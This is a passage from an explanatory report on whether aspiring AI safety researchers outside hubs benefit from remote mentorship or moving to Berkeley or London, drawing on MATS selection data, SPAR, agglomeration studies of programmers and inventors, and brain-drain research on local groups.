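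A remote mentored project gives her a supervisor, so she doesn't have to wait for a comment. But SPAR typically looks for mentors about as experienced as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Such a mentor can teach her a lot, though an employer in Berkeley may not know their standards. Employers are more likely to know the standards of SPAR mentors who work at places such as the policy research institute RAND and Apollo Research. How much a mentor's reference helps her therefore depends heavily on which project she joins.

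It also depends on how much time the mentor gives each person. SPAR's autumn 2025 round had about four mentees per project. Over 13 weeks, a mentor who gave a team of that size 2 hours a week would spend 6.5 hours per mentee, and one who gave 10 hours a week would spend 32.5. A MATS fellow gets a minimum of about 12 hours with a mentor over the whole programme. Some remote mentors therefore spend more time with each person than some MATS mentors do.

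Remote mentees have less time to do research, though. A SPAR mentee works 65 to 260 hours in total, at most about half as many as a MATS fellow. Teichman's interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A part-time project gives a mentor even less evidence for judging this.

### Whom MATS mentors chose in 2026

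The best check on these claims is MATS (2026), an unsigned website with 31 analyses of how MATS selects its fellows. The analyses use MATS's application records, mentors' private ratings and plans for its autumn 2026 round, so they almost certainly come from inside the organisation. One mentions work by "Sanyu", and according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, he runs its application process. The notes on method refer to a "project memory", which suggests that an AI agent did much of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables beside it, and the tables are more reliable.

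According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, and 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them, meaning that at least one stream listed them as people it wanted. MATS offered 126 of them a place and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses ranking as the main measure of success because the cohort's size limits offers but not rankings.

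Some groups did much better than others. The figures in the table for referees come from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, and those for returning applicants from MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

| Applicant's background | Ranked, among those with it | Ranked, among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| A referee at an AI safety organisation | 49 of 250 (19.6%) | 140 of 1,953 (7.2%) |
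| A referee in academic AI research | 87 of 772 (11.3%) | 102 of 1,431 (7.1%) |
| A referee in an industry other than AI | 13 of 296 (4.4%) | 176 of 1,907 (9.2%) |
| An earlier application to MATS | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation made the largest difference, which is consistent with the interviews. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because MATS collected references at the second of its three stages, and people it had rejected early often had none on record. Mentors ranked three of the 412 applicants with no references on record. Excluding those 412 raises the 7.2% to 8.9%.

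Such a reference also isn't essential. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation, and more had a referee in academic AI research than at a safety organisation. Four out of five applicants with a safety referee were not ranked. Applicants who know only university colleagues have worse odds, but many still succeed.

MATS also used a statistic called AUC to measure how well each piece of information separated the applicants mentors ranked from those they didn't. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

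Having a safety referee had an AUC of 0.568 among the 791 applicants who reached the last stage of MATS's empirical track. This is low partly because most applicants had no such referee, so most pairs of applicants tie. The figures for all applicants give an AUC of 0.58, so the advantage hardly shrank after the central scores had removed most of the weaker candidates.

The number of kinds of AI safety activity (such as courses or research programmes) that an applicant had listed had an AUC of only 0.525 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.547). This count gave someone who had taken five courses the same score as someone who had taken one. A fault in the form also mixed up the follow-up questions about which courses and programmes people had joined, so MATS couldn't compare SPAR alumni with people who had only taken an introductory course.

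Two other measures did somewhat better. Years of involvement in AI safety had an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer. A score for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched MATS's own had an AUC of 0.646. Applicants who understand the field's concerns therefore have a modest advantage, and reading a forum for long enough is one way to learn them.

Returning applicants did well at every stage. In the empirical track's last stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of them and 14.6% of first-timers. This gap of 11 percentage points was up from 9 earlier, even though the two groups' typical scores were almost the same, so mentors apparently valued something in the returning applicants that the scores missed. According to the website's commentary, mentors saw little difference between the groups by then, but that conclusion is based on the ratio of the two percentages,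 which had fallen from 2.4 to 1.8.

### Why the rankings don't prove cause

A reference may have little effect of its own. People with a referee at an AI safety organisation have often worked or studied with someone there, so they probably have more relevant experience, and a mentor might have ranked them for that experience without reading the reference. Returning applicants' results are similarly hard to interpret. Those who came close the first time may be the most likely to try again, some will have spent the year improving, and others may just know how to fill in the form. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so the answers can't be used to separate these explanations.

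The records also don't include how an applicant knew the referee, which matters more for someone in Ruta's position. The 250 people with a safety referee could have met their referees through a remote project, a job in London or a summer in Berkeley.

MATS could test the effect of references by hiding them from mentors for a random half of applicants and comparing the rankings. Nobody seems to have done this in AI safety, but Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran a related experiment on the freelancing site oDesk. She invited low-paid data-entry workers to apply for 10-hour jobs and hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants at random. Some got the site's usual short public evaluation, and others could get a detailed one describing their speed, accuracy and punctuality.

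Workers who got the job and a short evaluation were later more likely to have work than those who weren't hired, and they asked for higher wages and earned more. Detailed evaluations improved workers' prospects further. In that online market, a record of remote work for a stranger caused later job offers.

The size of the effect won't carry over to AI safety research, because data entry is much easier to judge and the later jobs were remote too. But the reason employers hire too few beginners may still apply. When an employer tries out an inexperienced worker and publishes the result, other employers benefit without paying for the trial. AI safety organisations face the same problem when they use scarce supervision on a newcomer who may then leave for a rival. Charitable funding for mentored programmes is one way around it. Teichman's interviewees also wanted something like Pallais's detailed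 evaluations, a standard report in which mentors assess each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence.

### Referees and later performance

References could help people get into MATS without identifying those who do the best research there. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared 86 fellows from the cohort before summer 2026. The 32 with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete records, scores from MATS's reviewers explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of referee didn't raise that figure.

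Fellows with a referee in academic AI research did worse than the rest, averaging 7.18 against 7.67. This fits the complaint about professors' praise, but one cohort is too small to settle it. The comparison also includes only people MATS had accepted. A fellow who got in without a well-known referee must have impressed the reviewers in some other way, which would shrink any difference. References could therefore help in choosing among 2,203 applicants and still do little to predict how well the accepted fellows perform.

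Written applications in general were a poor guide to mentors' ratings. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the information in them explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them. These results give employers some reason to prefer seeing someone work over reading about them.

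### An audition over the internet

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviews applicants' remote work before choosing which of them to bring to Berkeley. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025) describes the process for one round of his MATS stream. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He invites the best 32 or so to a paid five-week online programme, which ends with a full-time research sprint in pairs. He then chooses about eight of them, based largely on the sprint, to go to Berkeley for 12 weeks.

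Previous experience matters less than it would in résumé-based selection. Five of the eight fellows in an earlier cohort had done almost no interpretability research before. Among the participants in that cohort who didn't reach Berkeley with Nanda, five found other MATS mentors through the online programme, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

The 2026 selection data include 23 people Nanda had trained who also went through MATS's central scoring. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked five of the nine who had passed the scoring and eight of the 14 who had failed it, almost the same rate. MATS thinks most of the eight got in through Nanda's own process. If so, their rankings show that he disagreed with the scores, not that other mentors independently confirmed his judgement. Later ratings of their work would be needed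 to tell whether he or the scoring was right.

This is still the clearest example of someone earning a senior researcher's trust online. It also shows that an online programme can be designed to send people to a hub, since those who do well get a place in Berkeley. Ruta could do most of it from Kaunas. The events run from 5pm to 8pm UK time, which is 7pm to 10pm for her but the middle of the night in much of Asia. She would need two weeks off teaching for the sprint. But the format requires a senior researcher to spend a lot of time on people who won't become their fellows, so few mentors may be willing to copy it.

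### From a fellowship to a job

MATS's 2025 alumni survey asked how the programme had helped. The answers were:

| What alumni credited | Number of alumni |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in this table, with 32 mentions. MATS writes in its commentary that connections and résumés dominate the list, but that is true only if résumés, connections and references are counted as one category. Together they have 75 mentions, though some people probably gave more than one answer. It isn't clear how many of the survey's 123 respondents answered this question.

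The order was similar in the 2024 survey, when MATS asked alumni who had got past the first round of a job application how the programme had helped. Of these, 49% cited better skills and 38% cited credentials that employers could easily recognise. Only 8% thought MATS hadn't contributed.

People can gain some of these benefits without leaving home. A remote mentor can teach skills and write a reference, and a published paper improves a résumé wherever its author lives. Connections are probably harder to make remotely. In 2024, 82% of MATS alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentors. Remote participants have peers too, but no survey has compared remote and in-person participants.

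Some fellowships are also extended job trials. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, and an Anthropic job posting put the figure at over 40%. Fellows normally work in a shared office in Berkeley or London, though they can work remotely. Neither source gives a separate offer rate for remote fellows, so their chances could be the same or much worse.

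People can also apply to Anthropic directly from home. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. The company holds all its interviews by video and accommodates different time zones. But most of its staff live in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some who live further away come for one week a month. Online work can get Ruta an offer from Anthropic, but accepting it would probably mean moving or flying in every month.

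Outside research helps less with getting some jobs. Teichman found that AI companies mostly choose their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems, to build safety measures into their products. Governance organisations wanted people who had worked in government and knew how agencies operate and how to build relationships across political parties. They thought people learned this through internships and mentors in government offices, which a forum can't replace.

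### What an employer can learn from online work

An employer can judge from a forum post how its author chooses a question, reasons about it and explains the answer, without knowing the author or asking for a reference. This makes a good post the easiest way for a stranger to get noticed. But the employer can't tell how long the work took, what the author tried first, or how much a friend or an AI system contributed. Nanda encourages applicants to use language models but rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output. Polished prose is now much weaker evidence of effort than it once was, so the research behind the post has to be good enough to stand out.

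An open-source contribution shows that someone can write working code and fit it into a project that other people maintain. The project's public history often includes the reviewers' objections and the contributor's replies, so an employer can see how the person takes criticism. Several of Teichman's interviewees wanted fellows to practise this kind of shared engineering. A contributor who stays for months may also get a reference from a maintainer. But code shows less about whether someone can choose a promising research question, and AI now makes routine code easy to produce. The interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks.

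A mentored remote project can show the most about a candidate, because the mentor has seen the work in progress and knows whether the mentee noticed a mistake without help, kept going after a failed experiment and met deadlines. An employer has to trust the mentor to use that knowledge, so the same project helps a mentee more if the mentor is well known in the field. A mentee with a less known mentor can still publish the result and send it to a researcher whose opinion employers trust, or apply to a programme like Nanda's, where the selector looks at the work directly.

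## Whether moving makes researchers more productive

With a strong reference, Ruta might get an offer from Berkeley without leaving Kaunas, but she still wouldn't know whether moving would improve her research. Researchers in hubs may do well only because hubs attract people who would do well anywhere, in which case the field loses little if Ruta works remotely. It loses a lot if living near other researchers makes people better at research.

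### How selection can look like a benefit of moving

Researchers who move to a hub can publish more than those who stay even if moving changes nobody's output. This happens through a selection effect, meaning a difference between the groups that existed before anyone moved. For example, if an online community has 100 researchers, 20 strong ones might write three papers a year wherever they live, while the other 80 write one each. If employers in Berkeley hire 15 of the strong researchers and five of the others, the 20 who move write 50 papers a year, an average of 2.5 each. The 80 who stay write 90, an average of about 1.1 each.

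Economists try to remove this effect by following the same person over time. If a researcher wrote three papers a year both before and after moving, her output hasn't risen, even if she writes more than the people who stayed. But output can also change for reasons unrelated to moving, such as better software, so economists compare the change in movers' output with the change among similar people who stayed. If movers go from two papers a year to four while similar stayers go from two to three, moving accounts for one of the movers' two extra papers a year.

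This comparison can still be misleading if people move just as they are about to improve. A doctoral student who has recently learned to design good experiments will probably write more papers and also get more job offers. Careful studies therefore check whether movers were already improving faster than stayers before the move.

People may also work harder online while they are looking for a job. Abou El-Komboz (2024), in *Empirical Essays on Digital Platforms*, reports a study with Moritz Goldbeck of about 22,900 users of the code-sharing site GitHub who moved to another city. About a third of them changed employer at the same time. While job-hunting, these people contributed about 12% more public code than people who moved for other reasons. Much of the extra work went into projects in well-paid programming languages, and other developers bookmarked and copied those projects less.

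A before-and-after study can therefore miss a gain. Suppose a developer normally makes 100 contributions in a period, 112 while job-hunting and 105 after moving. Her output has fallen by 6% since the job search but is 5% above her usual rate.

The same data suggest that people start working with teams in a new city before they live there. From about six months before the recorded move, most of the movers' contributions to projects that the economists could link to a city went to teams in the new city. But the economists saw each person's location only about every six months and dated the move to the first time the new city appeared, so some people had probably moved earlier than recorded.

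### Programmers in larger clusters

GitHub users are a close match for online contributors to AI safety, because they work together through a website and could in principle live anywhere. Abou El-Komboz, Fackler and Goldbeck (2024), in *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations*, tested whether these users still benefit from living near others in their field. They grouped popular programming languages into five technologies and measured the size of a city's cluster as its share of a technology's users. When a cluster grew by 10%, for example from 10% of users to 11%, a developer there made 2.8% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes.

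The sample was 21,116 developers in the United States and Canada who contributed public code in every one of ten periods between 2015 and 2021. The economists compared each developer's output with their own output in other periods, and allowed for differences between projects and for changes that affected a whole city or programming language. The remaining changes in cluster size came from people moving, or from people taking up or dropping a technology. Some developers moved to a larger cluster, while others stayed put as their local cluster grew. The economists estimate that a developer who moved from Chicago to Seattle would make 19% more commits in the group of technologies that includes JavaScript.

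Their checks support the claim that cluster growth raised developers' output. Output didn't rise before a developer's cluster grew. It would have if developers whose output was already rising had gathered in growing clusters. The economists also predicted each cluster's growth from the activity of developers in other cities, which local events were unlikely to have caused. That method gave an increase in output of about 2%.

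But the size of the effect is uncertain. For a cluster 10% larger, the standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.3% to 5.2%. The simplest version of the model gave 1.1%, which the economists couldn't distinguish from zero. The estimate reached 2.8% only after they allowed for changes over time in each city.

The estimated gain from larger clusters is nearly the same for teams in a single city (2.9%) as for teams spread over several places (2.7%), although the paper's summary reports a larger gain for single-city teams. The single-city estimate is also too imprecise to rule out zero. Developers in larger clusters therefore seem to have contributed more to projects with distant colleagues too. Nearly all the gain was in contributions to other people's projects (3.1%), with little in developers' own (0.7%). If the same holds for AI safety, living in a hub could make someone more useful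 to an online project, so moving and online work would be complements.

The gains were strongest in clusters with between 0.67% and 13.5% of a technology's users. In bigger clusters, further growth added little. Results were similar without the ten largest cities, so the Bay Area alone didn't produce the effect. Abou El-Komboz concludes that companies may be able to avoid the most expensive hubs without losing much of the benefit. This supports having several medium-sized centres, but it doesn't help someone who has almost no colleagues nearby.

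In an earlier version of the paper, Abou El-Komboz and Fackler (2023) reported that about 90% of the location records were blank. They filled some of these from the same user's earlier or later records. They also saw only public code, so a developer who joined a company that keeps its code private might seem to have slowed down, or might drop out of the sample.

### Inventors, their cities and their employers

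The GitHub study borrowed its method from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors. Inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field produced noticeably more patents, and better ones. Abou El-Komboz and her colleagues estimate that the effect on programmers is four times as large as Moretti's, which implies that an inventor's output rises by roughly 0.7% when a cluster grows by 10%.

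Moretti's result doesn't show which neighbours help. A programmer who moves to Seattle may learn from people at other companies, or from colleagues at a large employer she joins there. In *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, presented at an economics conference in July 2026, Jin, Kermani and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by linking patents to the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors.

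When they counted all the inventors in a city and field together, as Moretti had, they also found a benefit from larger clusters. They then separated an inventor's own colleagues from everyone else in the city. Their estimates of the city's effect became smaller as they controlled for more:

| What the comparison controls for, besides the number of colleagues | Change in citation-weighted patents when a city has 10% more inventors at other firms |
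|---|---|
| City, field and year | +3.3% |
| The same, plus each inventor's own usual output | +1.3% |
| The same, plus each firm's usual output | −0.7% (indistinguishable from zero) |

The apparent benefit fell from 3.3% to 1.3% when the economists compared each inventor only with themselves, which shows how large a selection effect can be. The remaining 1.3% disappeared when they accounted for better firms choosing bigger cities.

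Inventors still benefited from having more colleagues in their own field. In a firm with 10% more inventors, each one produced about 2.2% more citation-weighted patents. The benefit was almost identical for people who changed firms and people who stayed. Jin et al. seem to have counted inventors across the whole firm, not only in one office, so their result doesn't show that colleagues need to share a building.

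For Ruta, this would make the choice of employer more important than the choice of city. Joining a strong interpretability team would help her, but moving to Berkeley on a grant and working alone might help very little. Jin and colleagues caution that cities can have other benefits, such as a larger choice of jobs. They were also able to match only a third of inventors to a job history.

Their work also raises the possibility that some of the 2.8% came from developers joining better companies, because the GitHub model controlled for a developer's usual output, project and city, but not their employer. Programmers could, however, share more across companies than inventors do. Neither study measured the effect of a shared office such as Constellation.

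### What an early computer network did for universities

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied what happens when researchers can work together more easily without moving. They used the dates when universities joined BITNET, a computer network that let American academics send e-mail and exchange files in the 1980s. Three universities had joined by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990.

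They took 16,495 papers published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For every pair of 270 American universities, they recorded whether researchers at the two had written a paper together in each year. They followed each pair over time and compared pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET with the rest. Joining made collaboration more common, by 40% according to the paper's introduction and by about 50% according to its results.

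Agrawal and Goldfarb also divided the universities into three equal groups by research funding. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones, possibly because researchers at the top universities could concentrate on winning grants and running expensive equipment while partners elsewhere analysed the data. A SPAR project can divide the work similarly, with a mentor in London choosing the question and mentees elsewhere running the experiments.

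Later work suggests that computer networks improved research as well as changing who wrote papers together. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in newly formed teams. *Communication costs in science* (2024) found that average citations per paper rose by more than 10% after a university joined NSFNET, a national network, but mostly at middle- and top-ranked institutions. People with little research support around them may therefore gain less from being online.

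But among pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university, those close together gained the most from BITNET. This fits Gaspar and Glaeser's idea that electronic contact can make meetings more valuable. A researcher at a middle-ranked university near Boston could e-mail someone at MIT and visit them the same week, which Ruta can't do from Kaunas.

The BITNET study also doesn't show how much Ruta would gain by moving, because Agrawal and Goldfarb compared universities that had a network with universities that didn't. It is good evidence that tools like e-mail, video calls and Discord let people outside the leading centres do more, but Ruta already has those tools and would need to know what Berkeley would add.

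### From programmers and inventors to AI safety

These studies give some reason to expect that researchers do better work among colleagues in their own field. They don't give a percentage that anyone could apply to AI safety, partly because they count commits and patents, which come in large numbers. A developer can make dozens of commits in six months, while an AI safety researcher might spend that time finding out that a plausible idea is wrong. One MATS mentor recalled a 2017 internship with Owain Evans that consisted mostly of sitting and thinking for three months. It produced a few blog posts, but the mentor believed it led to deeper thinking about AI safety afterwards. A count of papers or code would have left out most of its value.

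The field's small size is another problem. If AI safety has 1,100 full-time workers, the GitHub study's range of 0.67% to 13.5% would mean about 7 to 150 people. In a programming community of 100,000, it would mean 670 to 13,500. Seven researchers might be enough for a good weekly discussion, but they can't offer the range of expertise that 670 programmers can. The GitHub data don't show whether the share or the headcount matters. The economists got the same estimate with both, as expected, because their model already allowed for each technology's growth.

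The GitHub developers also lived in the United States or Canada throughout the study. Many already had colleagues nearby, and they didn't have to cross an ocean to join a bigger cluster. Ruta would gain more new neighbours than someone who leaves Chicago for Seattle, and she would start sharing working hours with collaborators in California. For these reasons, her gain could be larger than the study predicts. It could also be smaller, because the study included only people who kept contributing publicly for over five years, and some people who move abroad for research will leave the field.

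The data end in March 2021, before AI tools wrote much code. If AI makes code easier to produce, the number of commits will become a worse measure of what a programmer contributes, and choosing good questions will matter more. People may learn to choose good questions best from experienced colleagues, but none of these studies tested this.

### SPAR participants and MATS fellows

The closest thing to a comparison within AI safety is a bet Ryan Kidd offered in late 2025, during an online argument about MATS's standards. A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure said that the typical fellow had become weaker over the last few cohorts and that half of the fellows could barely explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical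 ability had risen.

He then brought up SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He said he would bet that SPAR participants had significantly less research impact on average than MATS fellows, "though there might be plenty of confounders here" (other differences between the groups that could explain the result). The critic, who had never claimed that MATS's selection was worse than useless, immediately accepted the prediction.

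Kidd wasn't arguing about location. He offered the bet to show that MATS is good at choosing people, so if he is right about the reason for the gap, it is a selection effect and says nothing about the value of Berkeley. The two programmes also differ in almost everything else that could affect someone's research:

| | MATS main programme | SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mainly an office in Berkeley or London | Participants' homes |
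| Selection | 4.3% of applicants accepted in summer 2025 | About three times as many people accepted, with no research experience required |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals (winter 2027) | No stipend |
| Total hours of research | 400 to 480 | 65 to 260 |
| Mentor's time per person | At least 10 to 12 hours | About 6.5 to 32.5 hours, for a team of four |

The difference in hours alone could produce a large gap in output. At the same output per hour, a fellow who works 480 hours produces 3.7 times as much as a mentee who works 130. Pay widens the gap, because a fellow with a stipend can give up other work, while an unpaid mentee may do research after a full day at a job. Mentoring could favour either programme.

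Some people also belong to both groups, so a paper that one of them writes later could count for either programme.

Kidd and the critic would also have trouble agreeing on who had won. Kidd pointed to mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores. The critic cared little about machine learning skill and wanted people who understood the risks and could judge which research matters. A fellow who publishes several competent experiments might satisfy Kidd but disappoint the critic.

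Kidd suggested a long-term study of several training programmes' outcomes. It would show how alumni differ, but it wouldn't separate the effect of being in an office from those of selection, pay and hours. Comparing remote and in-person fellows in the same programme would isolate the effect of the office better, because they pass the same selection and work the same hours. No programme seems to have published such a comparison. In the main MATS programme it could mislead, since MATS reserves remote places for exceptional candidates, who might do better than the others wherever they worked.

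The MATS extension would provide better evidence. In spring 2024 it had about 16 fellows in the London office and about 16 working remotely, and MATS could compare how much each group improved on its mentors' ratings from the main programme. But with groups this small, if fellows' improvement typically varied by one point out of ten, the two groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points before MATS could be reasonably confident the gap wasn't chance. With ten cohorts of that size, a gap of about 0.2 points would be enough.

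Why fellows work remotely would also matter. Those who do so because they prefer to work alone may differ from the rest in ways that affect their research. Fellows who would have come to the office but couldn't get a visa make a fairer comparison, because getting a visa has little to do with how good someone's experiments are.

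## What happens to the places researchers leave

If Ruta moves to Berkeley and does better research there, Kaunas may lose the only person who could have taught interpretability to its students. Economists call this kind of loss a brain drain. The opposite, brain gain, happens when the chance to emigrate leaves a place with more skilled people or more knowledge than it would otherwise have had. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, describe the choice between the two as one of the most contentious debates in their field. It matters most for small and poorer countries. In many of them, 10% to 50% of highly skilled people such as academics, inventors and engineers emigrate, according to Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*

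### Who trains when people can leave

When someone leaves, the place loses their work and the help they gave to others. But the chance to leave also leads more people to train in skills that could get them a job abroad, and some of them never go. Others go and come back with experience, or stay away and send home money, knowledge and contacts.

Suppose 100 people in a country train as engineers when nobody can emigrate, and 130 train once jobs abroad open up. If 20% of the 130 leave, 104 remain, which is four more than before. If 30% leave, 91 remain, which is nine fewer.

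In *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries*, Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008) found, using data on 127 countries, that people got more education where skilled workers had better prospects of emigrating. They then simulated the net effect for each country and found that those with few educated people and low emigration gained. In the 2006 working paper of the same study, they reported that more countries lost than gained and that the losses tended to be larger than the gains, although the largest developing countries all gained. In another version, Beine and colleagues found that emigration slowed economic growth where more than 20% of highly educated people left, or where more than 5% of the population had higher education.

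IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* finds that skilled emigration from the vast majority of developing countries is above the level that would maximise their income, especially in small countries and those in sub-Saharan Africa and Central America. But comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause, because places that many people leave differ in other ways that affect schooling. The World Bank's *How does high-skilled emigration affect countries of origin?*, which shares an author with the 2025 review, criticises the debate for relying heavily on anecdotes, theory and associations of this kind.

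### What leavers send back

Two studies of patents measured how much knowledge returns to the places people leave. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, studied 793 patents by inventors living in India. They paired each earlier patent that these inventors cited with one of the same age and technology that the inventors hadn't cited, then checked where the inventors of each patent in the pair lived.

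By design, about half the patents in this mixed pool were real citations. The share was 49% for patents by foreigners with no Indian connection, 56% for those by people with Indian surnames living abroad, and 89% for those by people living in India. Emigrants' patents were thus 13.5% more likely to be real citations than those of unconnected foreigners, and patents by people still in India were 81% more likely.

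In a simplified version of the economists' model, ten inventors live in one country and each learns from the other nine, which makes 90 one-way links. If one emigrates, 72 links remain among the nine who stay, and each of them keeps a link to the emigrant. These nine links replace 18 local ones, so each would need to carry twice as much knowledge as a local link to prevent a loss. In the Indian data, links to emigrants carried less than local ones, so total access to knowledge in this example would fall by about 14%.

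Most of that fall is the emigrant's own learning, which the model excludes once they live abroad. Each of the nine who stay loses only about 4% of what they had learned from the other inventors. Someone who cares about AI safety research rather than India would count only this smaller loss, because an AI safety researcher who moves to London is still working on the problem.

The 4% estimate is probably too low, though, because it assumes that emigrants are average inventors. The 22 patents in the data by people who later emigrated averaged 18 citations, while the others averaged 2.4. Similarly, 31% of the 1970s graduates of the elite engineering institute in Mumbai settled abroad, compared with about 7% of engineers in general.

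For the most important inventions, the most cited 5% of the Indian patents, the emigrants' advantage was slightly above 100%, and the advantage of living in India was much smaller than for the patents overall. This made Agrawal and colleagues hesitate to conclude that emigration never helps. In computers and communications, the field closest to AI, they found no clear advantage from living in the same country, though they had only 105 patents. An AI safety group might therefore lose less technical knowledge when a member leaves than a group of chemists would.

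Marta Prato's study of inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States is more favourable to emigration. In the five years after an inventor emigrated, co-inventors who stayed behind produced 16% more patents than the co-inventors of similar inventors who hadn't moved, according to *What happens when inventors migrate?*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of her work. The gains were largest where the emigrant and co-inventor kept working together.

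The two results are compatible, because Prato studied close collaborators while the Indian study compared people who shared only a nationality. The gains she found also wouldn't usually make up for the emigrant's lost output. Suppose that everyone in a team produces five patents in five years. If one member emigrates, the country loses five patents, and each remaining collaborator produces an extra 0.8. It would take seven collaborators to make up the difference, and more if the emigrant had been the most productive member.

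### Ten organisers

Local AI safety groups depend on having someone to run the next reading group. No group seems to publish how many organisers it trains and loses each year, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a group has 10 organisers, who each train an average of 0.4 new organisers a year, so the group gains four in the first year. If half of the original 10 leave for hubs that year, the group shrinks by 10%. If only 30% leave, it grows by 10%. The same rates would produce the same percentage change each year.

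| | Half leave each year | 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to hubs after 5 years | 20 | 18 |
| Organisers remaining after 5 years | 6 | 16 |
| Sent to hubs after 10 years | 33 | 48 |
| Organisers remaining after 10 years | 3 or 4 | 26 |

The group that loses half its organisers sends more people to hubs at first, but the group that keeps more of them overtakes it in the seventh year. For groups starting in December 2026, that would be 2033, which is also Ryan Kidd's central estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the only goal is to have as many people in hubs as possible, faster departures are better for anyone who expects AGI by 2028, and keeping more organisers is better for anyone who expects it in 2040.

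The date when the group with fewer departures catches up also depends on what one counts. Total years of work in hubs may be a better measure than the number of people who move, because people who arrive early have more time to work. By that measure, the group doesn't catch up until the tenth year, assuming everyone moves at the end of a year. But the organisers who stay also do useful work, and counting it would favour the slower rate of departure from the start, unless a person achieves much more in a hub than at home.

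In Prato's *The global race for talent* (2025), keeping people at home helps at first and hurts later, the reverse of the organiser example. The paper simulates a tax cut that would stop Europe losing inventors to the United States. Growth in European productivity would be 3% higher for the first 25 years but 3% lower in the long run, because American innovation would slow down and less of it would reach Europe. Prato measures the effect on Europe, while the organiser example counts people who reach hubs. Someone who gives more weight to the long run might therefore favour letting inventors leave Europe but persuading organisers to stay in Kaunas.

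In the example, brain gain would raise the rate of training. If the prospect of a job in Berkeley drew enough people into the group for each organiser to train 0.5 successors a year instead of 0.4, half the organisers could leave every year and the group would stay at 10. It would send 25 people to hubs in five years and 50 in ten, more than either group in the table. The rate could also fall if the people who leave are the best teachers.

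In *Changes in Community Dynamics*, Evan Gaensbauer worried that many local groups could shrink at the same time. If hubs rely on these groups for new people, and too many groups lose the organisers who keep them going, the supply of new people could collapse. He pointed out that the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising its grants for community builders partly as preparation for jobs elsewhere in the movement. It had also spent more than a year trying to help city and national groups survive changes of leadership, but he thought it was too early to judge the results.

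Some groups count members' departures as successes. Durham AI Safety, a student group in the north of England, lists members who took part in MATS or went on to study at Cambridge under the heading "Our Impact". Students would leave Durham anyway, so the group loses little by helping them go elsewhere. A group of settled professionals that measured its success this way would be counting the loss of members who might otherwise have stayed.

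All this assumes that organisers who stay are useful to the people around them. The Philadelphia reader who replied to Gaensbauer had come to doubt this, because people have to want to become more ambitious before anyone can help them. In the example, that would mean a much lower rate of training. If each organiser trained 0.1 successors a year, both groups would die out. After ten years, the group losing half its organisers annually would have sent about 12 people to hubs and the other group about 13, so asking people to stay would achieve almost nothing.

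The reader wasn't sure moving would be any better. A friend who had lived in the Bay Area had warned them that many of the projects there were "kinda dumb".

### Centres outside the Bay Area and London

Several cities have had an AI safety office or programme long enough to leave some record. None of these offices or programmes publishes where its members live a year or two later, which would settle whether members stay in the city.

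Trajectory Labs in Toronto comes closest to the shared offices that some critics of concentration want. It opened on 1 January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, and its founders soon reported about 30 members, who used the office for free. Most of those working full-time on AI safety were independent or worked remotely for nonprofits. One was a staff researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, another had a residency at FAR.AI in the Bay Area, and a third was finishing a MATS extension. These people were doing AI safety work without living in a hub, at least at that moment. But they may have lived in Toronto for years before the office opened, so their presence doesn't show that the office kept them there.

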